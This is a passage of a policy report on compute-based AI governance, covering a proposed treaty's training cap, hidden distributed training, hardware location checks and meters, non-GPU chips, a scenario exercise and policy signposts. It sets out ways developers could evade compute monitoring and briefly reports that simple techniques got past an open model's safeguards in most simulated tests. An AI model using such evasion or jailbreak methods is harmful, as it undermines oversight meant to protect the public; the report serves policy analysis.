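Rahman, who also works at MIRI, concludes from simulations that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed the cap using only sites too small to require monitoring. The simulations extrapolate a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. They also assume that the developer has enough good training data. These uncertainties are serious for a frontier-sized run but matter less for the treaty's cap, because Covenant-72B had already come within a factor of two of it.

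According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, large companies have already trained several frontier models by combining data centres. Those sites are big enough to find, and the treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. The 2023 executive order would have been less suited to such runs because it defined a cluster as machines at a single site.

Rahman rates six possible responses to hidden distributed training:

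| Response | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on a site's total memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
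| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four together. The memory limit addresses a gap in rules that count only processing speed. In distributed training, each site has to hold a copy of the model, so chips with a lot of memory are especially useful even if they are slow. Rahman proposed a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and the treaty's text now includes it. A developer who stayed below the limit would have to train a smaller model or split the model across slow connections.

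This would still allow a secret run, but the run would need more sites, equipment and staff, giving investigators and whistleblowers more chances to discover it. Many small sites are harder for inspectors to find than one large building, and finding them depends on sales records and informants. So distributed training makes it more urgent to know where chips are before a treaty begins.

### Location checks, licences and meters

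Hardware could make that easier. In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

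A location check only provides information, but *offline licensing* also lets an authority restrict what a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. In a version proposed at RAND, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired.

The most ambitious idea is a meter that counts a chip's operations. One design spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. The cheapest design reuses counters already on the chip, but Nvidia built those to find faults and did not protect them against a dishonest owner. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly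 cooperate, and the sealed processor for treaties.

The readiness ratings in Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy, which also covers measures outside the chip, include:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; power monitoring; on-site inspections; export controls |
| Near-term engineering | Location checks in software; a chip registry; identity checks on cloud customers |
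| Needs research and development | Compute meters; proof of how a developer trained a model; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them; network limits built into chips |

A treaty would most need the mechanisms in the third row, because rival governments won't take each other's word. Ansari argues that these mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, since even a state would find it hard to alter thousands of chips one by one.

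Scher and colleagues expect suitable mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. They think adding them to existing chips could then take only one or two years if governments had already located the chips. However, Rahman notes that some older chips lack the firmware this requires. Until the mechanisms are in place, the treaty depends on inspectors in data centres.

Congress is considering a more modest step as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December 2026. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check whether AI chips had been diverted to forbidden destinations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but periodic inspections of the buyer would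 qualify. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip having to report its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced.

The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software to help customers monitor their chips, including their location. The software would help honest owners prove that their chips hadn't moved, but smugglers would have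 no reason to install it.

All these mechanisms need the chip's designer to cooperate. Nvidia, with its large share of the market, could put them into most new AI chips. If buyers moved to a different architecture, its designer would have to build the mechanisms again.

### Chips that are not GPUs

Whether a new chip architecture would escape a treaty depends on who can make it and what it needs. Four alternatives to the GPU have attracted serious investment:

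| Chip architecture | Maturity | Needs an advanced factory? | Needs high-bandwidth memory? | Likely designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale | On sale and in use for large models | Yes | No | Very few companies |
| Analogue in-memory | Prototypes and small products | Not always | Not if the model fits on the chip | Large firms and startups |
| Optical | Prototypes for computing; optical links already common | For the electronics, not for most optical parts | Probably, for large models | Startups and universities |
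| Brain-inspired | Research machines | The leading examples do | No, in the leading examples | Large firms and universities |

A *wafer-scale* chip uses nearly a whole disc of silicon, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The third version from Cerebras, an American company, was announced in 2024. It is about 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of fast memory on the wafer, so it doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that is a bottleneck for other AI chips. A treaty could still cover it without much difficulty, because TSMC makes it with an advanced process and each chip is large, expensive and easy to count. Since a large model's parameters sit in separate memory units, a limit on a site's memory would have to include those units.

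*Analogue in-memory* chips avoid moving parameters between memory and processor. They store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell multiplies the voltage by the conductance to give a current, and joining the output wires of several cells adds their currents. The method is efficient but imprecise, so it suits inference better than training, which requires many tiny, accurate changes to the parameters.

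The analogue chip that IBM described in 2023 had 35 million memory cells. At one cell per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 19,000 of these chips. IBM used a fairly advanced 14-nanometre process, but the startup Mythic built an analogue chip in a 40-nanometre process, which far more factories can run. The treaty defines AI chips as those made in a process of 28 nanometres or finer, so it would need a new definition if older factories began to produce useful analogue chips.

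*Optical* chips calculate with light. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter published results from a prototype that performed 65.5 trillion operations per second, about 7% of an H100's speed, and ran small models with nearly normal accuracy. Light waves are much larger than modern transistors, so the optical parts gain little from the most advanced factories. But the chip still needs ordinary electronics to store data and convert it to light and back. For now, optical links between ordinary chips, such as those in Huawei's CloudMatrix, matter more.

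*Brain-inspired* chips imitate nerve cells, which send pulses only when there is a signal to pass on. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, combines 1,152 such chips and simulates about 1.15 billion nerve cells. Intel makes the chips with a process that uses ASML's most advanced machines. The larger obstacle is software, because developers train today's leading models with methods that suit GPUs. Brain-inspired chips would seriously threaten the treaty mainly if a new model architecture came with them.

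Wafer-scale chips are the most mature of the four and among the easiest to control. Analogue chips could eventually weaken a treaty the most, because they might not need advanced factories, but the published prototypes were very far from being able to train a large model. If analogue chips become useful for inference first, they would weaken a treaty sooner if it had to monitor inference than if it only had to prevent training.

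### Controlling factories or specifications

A limit on a finished chip's specification is easy to check and can exempt ordinary chips, but the usual measures do not fit some chip architectures. An analogue chip has no exact number of bits per operation, and a brain-inspired chip performs a different number of operations for each input. The treaty's broader definition of AI chips covers any hardware that people could effectively use for AI, but officials would still need a way to convert the performance of analogue and brain-inspired chips into H100 equivalents.

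Controls on manufacturing restrict or monitor lithography machines, memory production and the factories themselves. They don't need this description, and they still cover a new chip architecture that uses the same factories. Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Ansari rates monitoring new factories and restricting chipmaking equipment as deployable now.

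The treaty treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips. Member countries could generally buy AI chips from one another, but the council would have to approve each sale of equipment unanimously, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after it had left the treaty. The council could also cap yearly production so that nobody built up a large stock.

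Manufacturing controls have their own weaknesses. They don't cover chips that buyers already own, and they can affect phones and other products made in the same factories. They also depend on production staying concentrated. Barnett doubts that AI chips can soon be made without enormous factories, since new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. China's effort to build its own industry is a more immediate concern. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation.

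That risk is greater for an export limit aimed at China than for a treaty that includes it. Even so, Huawei's record supports controlling manufacturing, because the company's main constraint is the number of chips it can make. If a government expects chip designs to change, it should focus more on controlling production and use specifications mainly to decide which finished chips need tracking.

### Privacy, cost and concentrated power

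Monitoring what chips do can expose personal data, trade secrets and military work. Under the treaty, inspectors would examine code and data on site and could not take copies away. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would protect secrets but weaken verification where a rival would most suspect a hidden project. Ansari concludes that better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict between privacy and verification. Better engineering also would not help researchers who would have to answer questions about their work and could not publish some of it.

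Scher and colleagues accept that under the treaty the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue, and that few individuals own 16 H100s. But their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

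People who think the danger is much smaller have little reason to support the full treaty, but they might still support some of the preparations Barnett recommends, such as tracking existing chips, putting location checks into new ones and keeping chip production concentrated. Barnett would also encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, which would make chips easier to track but give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

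The hardest objection is that a government that can switch off chips remotely has power over every country that depends on them. Ansari expects many states to refuse. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a reactor but cannot shut it down from abroad. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. The treaty would also give the United States and China vetoes that smaller countries would lack, and would permit military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

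Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because the first people to build a controllable superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten, might gain unrivalled power. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, if one is under way, but it doesn't show that smaller countries could trust the treaty's leaders. Those countries would have more reason to accept chips that report their location or total use but can't be switched off from abroad, even though enforcement would then depend on inspections and sanctions.

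## Comparing the controls across many possible futures

Governments and researchers designed these controls for different purposes, so a technical change that makes one ineffective may leave another working. The table compares the controls under the four changes that matter most: a jump in efficiency, a new model architecture, a new chip architecture and more reliance on inference.

| Control | What it measures | Objective | Changes that break it | Speed of revision |
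|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer limits, 1990s | Calculated speed of one machine | Keep a military lead | New chip architecture | Three and a half years from the 1996 limit to the next increase; over eight years to get a new formula |
| US AI chip limits since 2022 | Processing speed, later also density and memory bandwidth | Keep a lead over China | New chip architecture; more inference, where a rule counts only processing speed | 11 and 17 months after news of Nvidia's replacement chips |
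| EU training-compute threshold | FLOP used in training | Spot the most capable models | Efficiency jump; new model architecture; more inference | The Commission can act without a new law, but has made no change in 17 months of discussion |
| Treaty cap with cluster monitoring | FLOP used in training; speed and memory of each cluster | Prevent all dangerous training | Efficiency jump; new model architecture; more inference | Immediate for 30 days, after which the US and China must agree |
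| Meters on chips | FLOP performed by each chip | Let others verify a limit | New chip architecture | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Sales of lithography machines and other tools | Keep a lead, or keep new chips traceable | New chip architecture that needs no advanced factory | Weeks to change a rule, years to feel the effect |

Four of the six controls are vulnerable to a new chip architecture. The European threshold and the treaty cap are vulnerable to the other three changes instead.

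### Twelve futures

An invented example shows how much change some of these controls could absorb. Suppose that a capability of concern takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. After t years it takes:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ (g^t × s × J)

The yearly gain in efficiency, g, is 3, 10 or 60, which covers most published estimates. The saving from inference, s, is 1 (no saving) or 30. A saving of 30 means that a model trained with a thirtieth of the compute can do as well by running for longer. At the exchange rates Ord uses, that would take between 30 and about 1,250 times the ordinary inference. J is the factor by which a new model architecture, arriving after one year, cuts the compute needed, and is either 1 (no difference) or 100. Combining these values gives 12 futures. They are for illustration, and nobody has estimated how likely each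 one is.

The exercise tests three controls over three years:

- a *fixed threshold* of 10^25 FLOP, like the European one
- a *falling threshold* that starts at 10^25 and shrinks steadily to a third of its level each year
- *cluster monitoring*, in which inspectors watch every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, as in the treaty

A control holds in a future if, for the whole three years, nobody can train a model with the capability while staying under the limit. This is a pass-or-fail test. Under regret, which compares a policy with its alternatives, a control would score better for failing less badly than the others.

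The fixed threshold is a tenth of the compute needed today, so it fails once the compute needed has fallen more than tenfold. If neither inference nor a new architecture makes a difference, that takes:

time to expiry = log 10 ÷ log g

The result is 2.1 years at threefold progress, 1.0 year at tenfold and 0.56 years (just under seven months) at 60-fold. The American government took longer than 0.56 years to respond to each of Nvidia's replacement chips.

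Cluster monitoring fails when a cluster just small enough to escape it can do the training. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues rates one H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a hidden cluster of 16 runs for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of its peak speed:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 40% × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about one part in 2,030 of the 10^26 FLOP needed today.

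| g | s | J | FLOP needed after three years | Fixed threshold fails after | Falling threshold fails after | Cluster monitoring fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^23 | At once | At once | Holds |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^21 | At once | At once | 1.0 year |
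| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | Holds |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 3.3 × 10^21 | At once | At once | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 3.3 × 10^19 | At once | At once | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.56 years | 0.77 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 | 30 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^19 | At once | At once | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 0.56 years | 0.77 years | 1.0 year |
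| 60 | 30 | 100 | 1.5 × 10^17 | At once | At once | 1.0 year |

The fixed threshold holds in none of the 12 futures, the falling threshold in one and cluster monitoring in three. With so few uncertain quantities, there is no need for scenario discovery, the computer search for conditions that failures share. All the failures depend on g^t × s × J, the total fall in the compute needed:

- The fixed threshold fails once the total fall exceeds 10-fold.
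- The falling threshold fails once the total fall exceeds 10 × 3^t, which is 270-fold after three years.
- Cluster monitoring fails once the total fall exceeds about 2,030-fold.

The falling threshold does little better than the fixed one because it corrects for only one trend. It works if efficiency improves threefold a year and nothing else changes. Cluster monitoring doesn't adapt, but it starts with a much larger margin. It still fails in every future with the hundredfold jump, and it would last only 3.3 years if efficiency improved tenfold a year and nothing else changed.

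### What the exercise leaves out

The scores don't include the burden each control would impose. After three years, the falling threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less compute than the small groups behind Covenant-72B used to train it across separate sites. At that level, many harmless developers would have to report. Ansari cites a warning that lowering limits far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work.

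Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some would not fall under European law because they will be available only in other countries. But 165 models would be more than four for each of the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit.

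The scores also assume that nobody cheats. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 separate jobs of 10^22. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

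Cluster monitoring depends on finding the clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If inspectors could find only clusters above 1,000 H100s, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and monitoring would hold up in one future instead of three. Monitoring would also hold up in only one future if three hidden clusters of 16 H100s could train one model together without wasting compute.

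Faster chips are also missing. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, computing power equal to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $177,000 three years later. Many more people could then afford a cluster above the treaty's limit, and inspectors would have to find all of those clusters. A hidden cluster within the limit could not do more with faster chips, because the limit is set in H100 equivalents.

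### Controls that protect a lead

This exercise would be a poor test of an export limit, which has a different objective. Suppose the limit holds a rival to a tenth of the leading country's compute, and both sides learn of new methods at the same time. Then g, s and J help both equally, and the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in all 12 futures.

The lead is less secure when measured in time, because faster progress shortens it. A government that wanted to stay at least a year ahead would succeed in the eight futures with threefold or tenfold progress, but in the four with 60-fold progress its lead would be about seven months.

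In four of those eight, a new architecture would still erase the leader's lead on some capabilities. The rival starts a factor of 10 behind, and the new architecture gives both sides a factor of 100, so the rival immediately passes the leader's old position by a factor of 10. Both sides gain every capability in that range on the same day, and the leader keeps its lead only on harder ones.

A short lead can still be worth having. Pilz and colleagues note that when AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, the best one may take most of the reward even if it is only slightly better. A military planner might value a seven-month lead for the same reason. But an export limit fails if the rival makes, smuggles or rents enough chips to close the gap, and none of the 12 futures includes that possibility.

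A reporting threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning compare fixed thresholds with one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. They project the total compute available for AI, then divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each step had about the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more steps, while the relative threshold always covers only the top one. Their median forecast for the relative threshold is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

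That would give the Commission's unit more than two people for each new model. But a relative threshold would be useless for guarding the capability in the exercise. If it started at a tenth of Grok 4's compute and rose fourfold a year, it would exceed the falling amount of compute the capability requires in just over three months, even in the slowest future.

### Combining controls

Using all three controls from the exercise together would work in three of the 12 futures, the same number as cluster monitoring alone. The one future in which the falling threshold holds is also one of those three. All three controls fail because the capability takes too little compute, so adding another control helps only if it fails for a different reason.

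Capability tests are one candidate, since they don't depend on how much compute a developer used. In all 12 futures, good tests of every model on sale would help against companies that trade openly. They would do nothing against a secret project, where cluster monitoring would remain the main defence. Ansari argues that controls tied only to training compute will eventually need capability tests alongside them, and *Beyond Training* finds growing agreement that training thresholds aren't enough on their own.

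Limits on research instead slow the fall in the compute needed. In the exercise, cutting yearly progress from tenfold to threefold would extend the life of cluster monitoring from 3.3 years to 6.9, if nothing else changed. Scher and colleagues calculate that without research limits, threefold yearly progress would shrink the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch to a third of its size each year. If it started at 16 H100s, it would be less than one H100 after three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

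Research limits would not remove the danger of a sudden change. Even if they stopped ordinary progress completely, the thirtyfold inference saving and the hundredfold jump together would still cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,000, enough to defeat cluster monitoring. A jump also gives less warning than a steady trend.

Controls that look separate may have a common weakness. Barnett maps which failures could cause or worsen others. If research restrictions failed, distributed training could advance, algorithms could keep improving and a new paradigm could appear, all at once. If states refused international verification, it would become harder to track old and new chips and to trust the monitors inside data centres, and research restrictions might fail too. A treaty with four or five layers of protection could therefore lose most of them because of a single diplomatic dispute.

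Two controls catch fewer secret projects between them if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring misses 30% of secret projects and informants miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, 15% of projects escape both. If the same secrecy defeats both controls, as many as 30% escape, in which case informants catch no project that monitoring misses.

The best additions are therefore controls that rely on different people and different evidence. Manufacturing limits depend on a few factories and equipment makers, while whistleblowing depends on staff acting on their consciences, so being able to evade one doesn't help a developer evade the other. But every addition costs money and reduces privacy, and a government that only wants reports from large companies has little reason to adopt them all. A government trying to prevent even a single dangerous model has much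 more reason, but the exercise suggests that a large enough jump would make every compute-based control ineffective.

### Whether the chosen ranges decide the result

A critic could say that choosing 60 for the fastest progress and 100 for the jump decided the outcome. Planners have faced this objection before. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines studies that test policies across many futures without judging which are likely, and finds that these studies still contain hidden assumptions about how wide each range should be and whether the uncertain quantities are independent.

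Both assumptions cause problems here. The exercise multiplies g, s and J as though they were independent. But MIRI's 60-fold estimate already includes gains from post-training, which is how developers teach a model to use long reasoning, so multiplying it by another 30 probably counts some progress twice. The most extreme future is hard to believe, because the capability needs only 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP after three years, which one H100 could perform in under seven minutes. Without the three futures that combine 60-fold progress with another saving, cluster monitoring holds in three of the remaining nine, which sounds better even though the policy is the same.

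The hundredfold jump is also much larger than the best-known precedent, the transformer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The gain may have been larger at the frontier, since the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design seems to grow with scale, but a hundredfold jump is still a pessimistic assumption.

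McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, offer a partial defence. In a case study, they found that the choice of futures had a large effect on how robust each option appeared but only a small effect on the order in which the options ranked. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how far this is true here:

| Change to the exercise | Fixed threshold holds in | Falling threshold holds in | Cluster monitoring holds in |
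|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Architecture jump is 7.2-fold, not 100-fold | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Gundlach's 1.6-fold yearly progress replaces 60-fold | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Inspectors watch clusters above 8 H100s | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Hidden cluster uses 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Hidden cluster runs for a year, not 90 days | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
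| Inspectors find only clusters above 10,000 H100s | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Changing the assumptions about the future alters the scores considerably, and one change doubles the score for cluster monitoring, but the ranking of the controls stays the same. The ranking is less stable when the assumptions about enforcement change. Monitoring loses its advantage if a hidden developer is patient, and it ranks below the falling threshold if inspectors can find only very large sites. A government choosing between these controls would therefore learn more from testing how small a cluster its inspectors can find than from debating whether 60-fold progress is realistic.

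The failure conditions are more useful than the scores out of 12 because they don't depend on the chosen ranges. They still assume that the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If it takes 10^25, every margin shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the fixed threshold has no margin from the start. Researchers can estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling, but for most dangerous capabilities they don't know what it is today.

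## Signposts that should trigger a change of policy

If officials know the conditions under which a control would fail, they know how much change it can absorb. To use that knowledge, they need a quantity they can measure, a value at which to start work, and a replacement prepared in advance. England's Environment Agency has all three for flood defences on the Thames. Researchers already publish some of the measurements for AI hardware, but governments have mostly not said how they would respond.

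### How early to start

A control's *safety margin* is the compute that a dangerous capability takes, divided by the most compute someone can use without coming under the control. In the invented example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP, the margin was 10 for a threshold of 10^25 and about 2,030 for cluster monitoring. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the margin shrinks by a factor of g each year. A replacement that takes L years will arrive in time only if officials follow this rule:

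begin the change while the safety margin is still above g^L

This adapts the Thames formula to a margin that shrinks by a constant factor each year. If a policy change takes a year and a half, officials have to begin while the margin is above about 5 if progress is threefold a year, or about 32 if it is tenfold. With a margin of 10, they could wait another seven months at the threefold rate, but at the tenfold rate they should have started six months ago.

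A year and a half is a realistic lead time, judging by how long governments have taken so far:

| Change | Time | Margin needed at 3-fold progress | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the US rule on H200 sales | 38 days | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Objection period for an EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.8 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 7.7 |
| US response to Nvidia's A800 | 11 months | 2.7 | 8.3 | 43 |
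| US response to Nvidia's H20 | 17 months | 4.7 | 26 | 330 |
| Developing and spreading meters on chips | 5.5 to 8 years | 420 to 6,600 | 316,000 or more | 6 billion or more |

The first two rows cover only the legal steps. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can add another three. Deciding to act takes much longer. The Commission spent 17 months in discussion without setting a new threshold. Preparing a decision in advance therefore saves more time than speeding up the procedure.

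The rule assumes steady progress. To cover a sudden jump as well, the margin has to be multiplied by the size of the jump. A 7.2-fold jump, the estimate for the transformer, would raise the two margins from 5 and 32 to about 37 and 228.

No one knows g either. MIRI's analysis gives an estimate of 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. With a lead time of 18 months, that interval puts the starting margin between 3 and 2,800. Officials don't have to settle the number if the first step takes little effort. Drafting a rule too early wastes some staff time, but if they draft it too late, they may lose the control.

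### Six things to watch

The most direct signpost is the least compute anyone has used to train a model to a fixed score. According to the data behind MIRI's estimate, in September 2025 that was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a score of 65 on an index of ten benchmarks, achieved by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A commenter on the analysis predicted that a year later the figure would be about 3 × 10^23, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That would be a 13-fold fall in a year, within a range of roughly 4-fold to 63-fold, so a new measurement would help show which rate to plan for.

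An old measurement has the same effect as a slow government response, because the margin has kept shrinking in the meantime. The September 2025 figure is more than 14 months old. Adding that to a lead time of 18 months raises the margin needed from 5 to about 19 if progress is threefold a year, and from 32 to about 500 if it is tenfold. Prices are a more current check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, though cheaper hardware and competition account for part of that.

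The *open-weight lag* is the time that models with public parameters take to match the best closed models. It is roughly how long a government has between first seeing a capability and losing control over who can use it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high to the open model's release. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A trigger should use the lag at release, which stays fixed as time passes. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

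The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.3 shows what a government can lose in that time. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, so that trusted defenders could look for weaknesses first. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated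 tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's experiments support their concern. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though the same approach did not work on Chrome.

If governments responded to a closed model as slowly as the United States responded to Nvidia's replacement chips, an open model would arrive well before they acted.

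The share of compute that goes to inference is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but the figure combines training and inference. The share is also a weak signpost by itself, since a company that gains customers will do more inference even if its models stay the same. The trigger proposed below therefore also relies on capability tests.

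Developers of distributed training usually publish their results, so the largest run is easy to track. The record grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in 2026. If that pace continues, a trigger at a tenth of the legal limit would give one to two years' warning.

No established statistic tracks frontier work done on chips that current measures describe badly. Google's TPUs are not among these chips, since officials can score them much as they score Nvidia's. A partial substitute is Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, which Bogaart and colleagues say captures improvements that FLOP per second can miss. If new chips kept improving much faster on the index than in processing speed, a limit on processing speed would be becoming less useful.

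On the concentration of chip supply, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The world's quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year, so even if a country's share stayed at 10%, it would receive about 2.5 times as much new compute each year as it did the year before. Barnett warns that enough untracked chips could defeat a halt even if most of the world's supply remained easy to find. Officials also need to know where chips are made, because manufacturing limits depend on that.

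The table combines these signposts into a plan. The triggers and responses are this report's proposals, and the sources of the readings have not endorsed them.

| Signpost | Data source | Latest reading | Proposed trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least compute for a fixed capability | Compute estimates and test scores, as combined by MIRI | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a score of 65 (September 2025) | Safety margin below 32 | Lower the limit, and start moving duties from models to developers |
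| Open-weight lag | Raschka, Barry, AISI | About 3 months overall (December 2026); 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (October 2026) | Under 6 months at release in a dangerous field, in two separate measurements | Give defenders early access, and start monitoring inference |
| Inference share of compute | Company filings, industry forecasts | 47% in 2025, according to McKinsey | 60%, or a dangerous capability that appears only with 100 times the usual inference | Start monitoring inference |
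| Largest distributed run | Developers' own reports | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (2026) | A tenth of the limit in force | Register chips, and limit each site's memory |
| Frontier work on chips outside current measures | Developers and cloud companies would have to report it | None | 5%, or the first frontier model trained mainly on such chips | Write a new formula, and rely more on manufacturing limits |
| Concentration of chip supply | Epoch AI's import data, factory output | 72% of compute delivered since 2022 is in the US, about 10% in China | A tenth of a year's new compute made in factories beyond the reach of export rules | Tighten equipment limits, and locate chips already sold |

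On these readings, distributed training has passed the trigger for the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP but not for the European threshold. The first signpost depends on which capability is dangerous. If models become dangerous at a score of 65, the European threshold had no margin left by September 2025, because DeepSeek had reached that score with 38% of the compute. Cluster monitoring had a margin of about 78, which would have fallen to about 6 a year later if the commenter was right.

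### One pathway, from training to inference

A government that starts with a compute threshold like the European one should begin the first move when the safety margin falls below 32, or when testers find two models in a year that stay under the threshold but match models above it. The prepared replacement is a law that bases developers' duties on their AI spending and keeps the threshold as a first filter. In the invented example, the margin is already only 10, so the government would begin work on the new law immediately.

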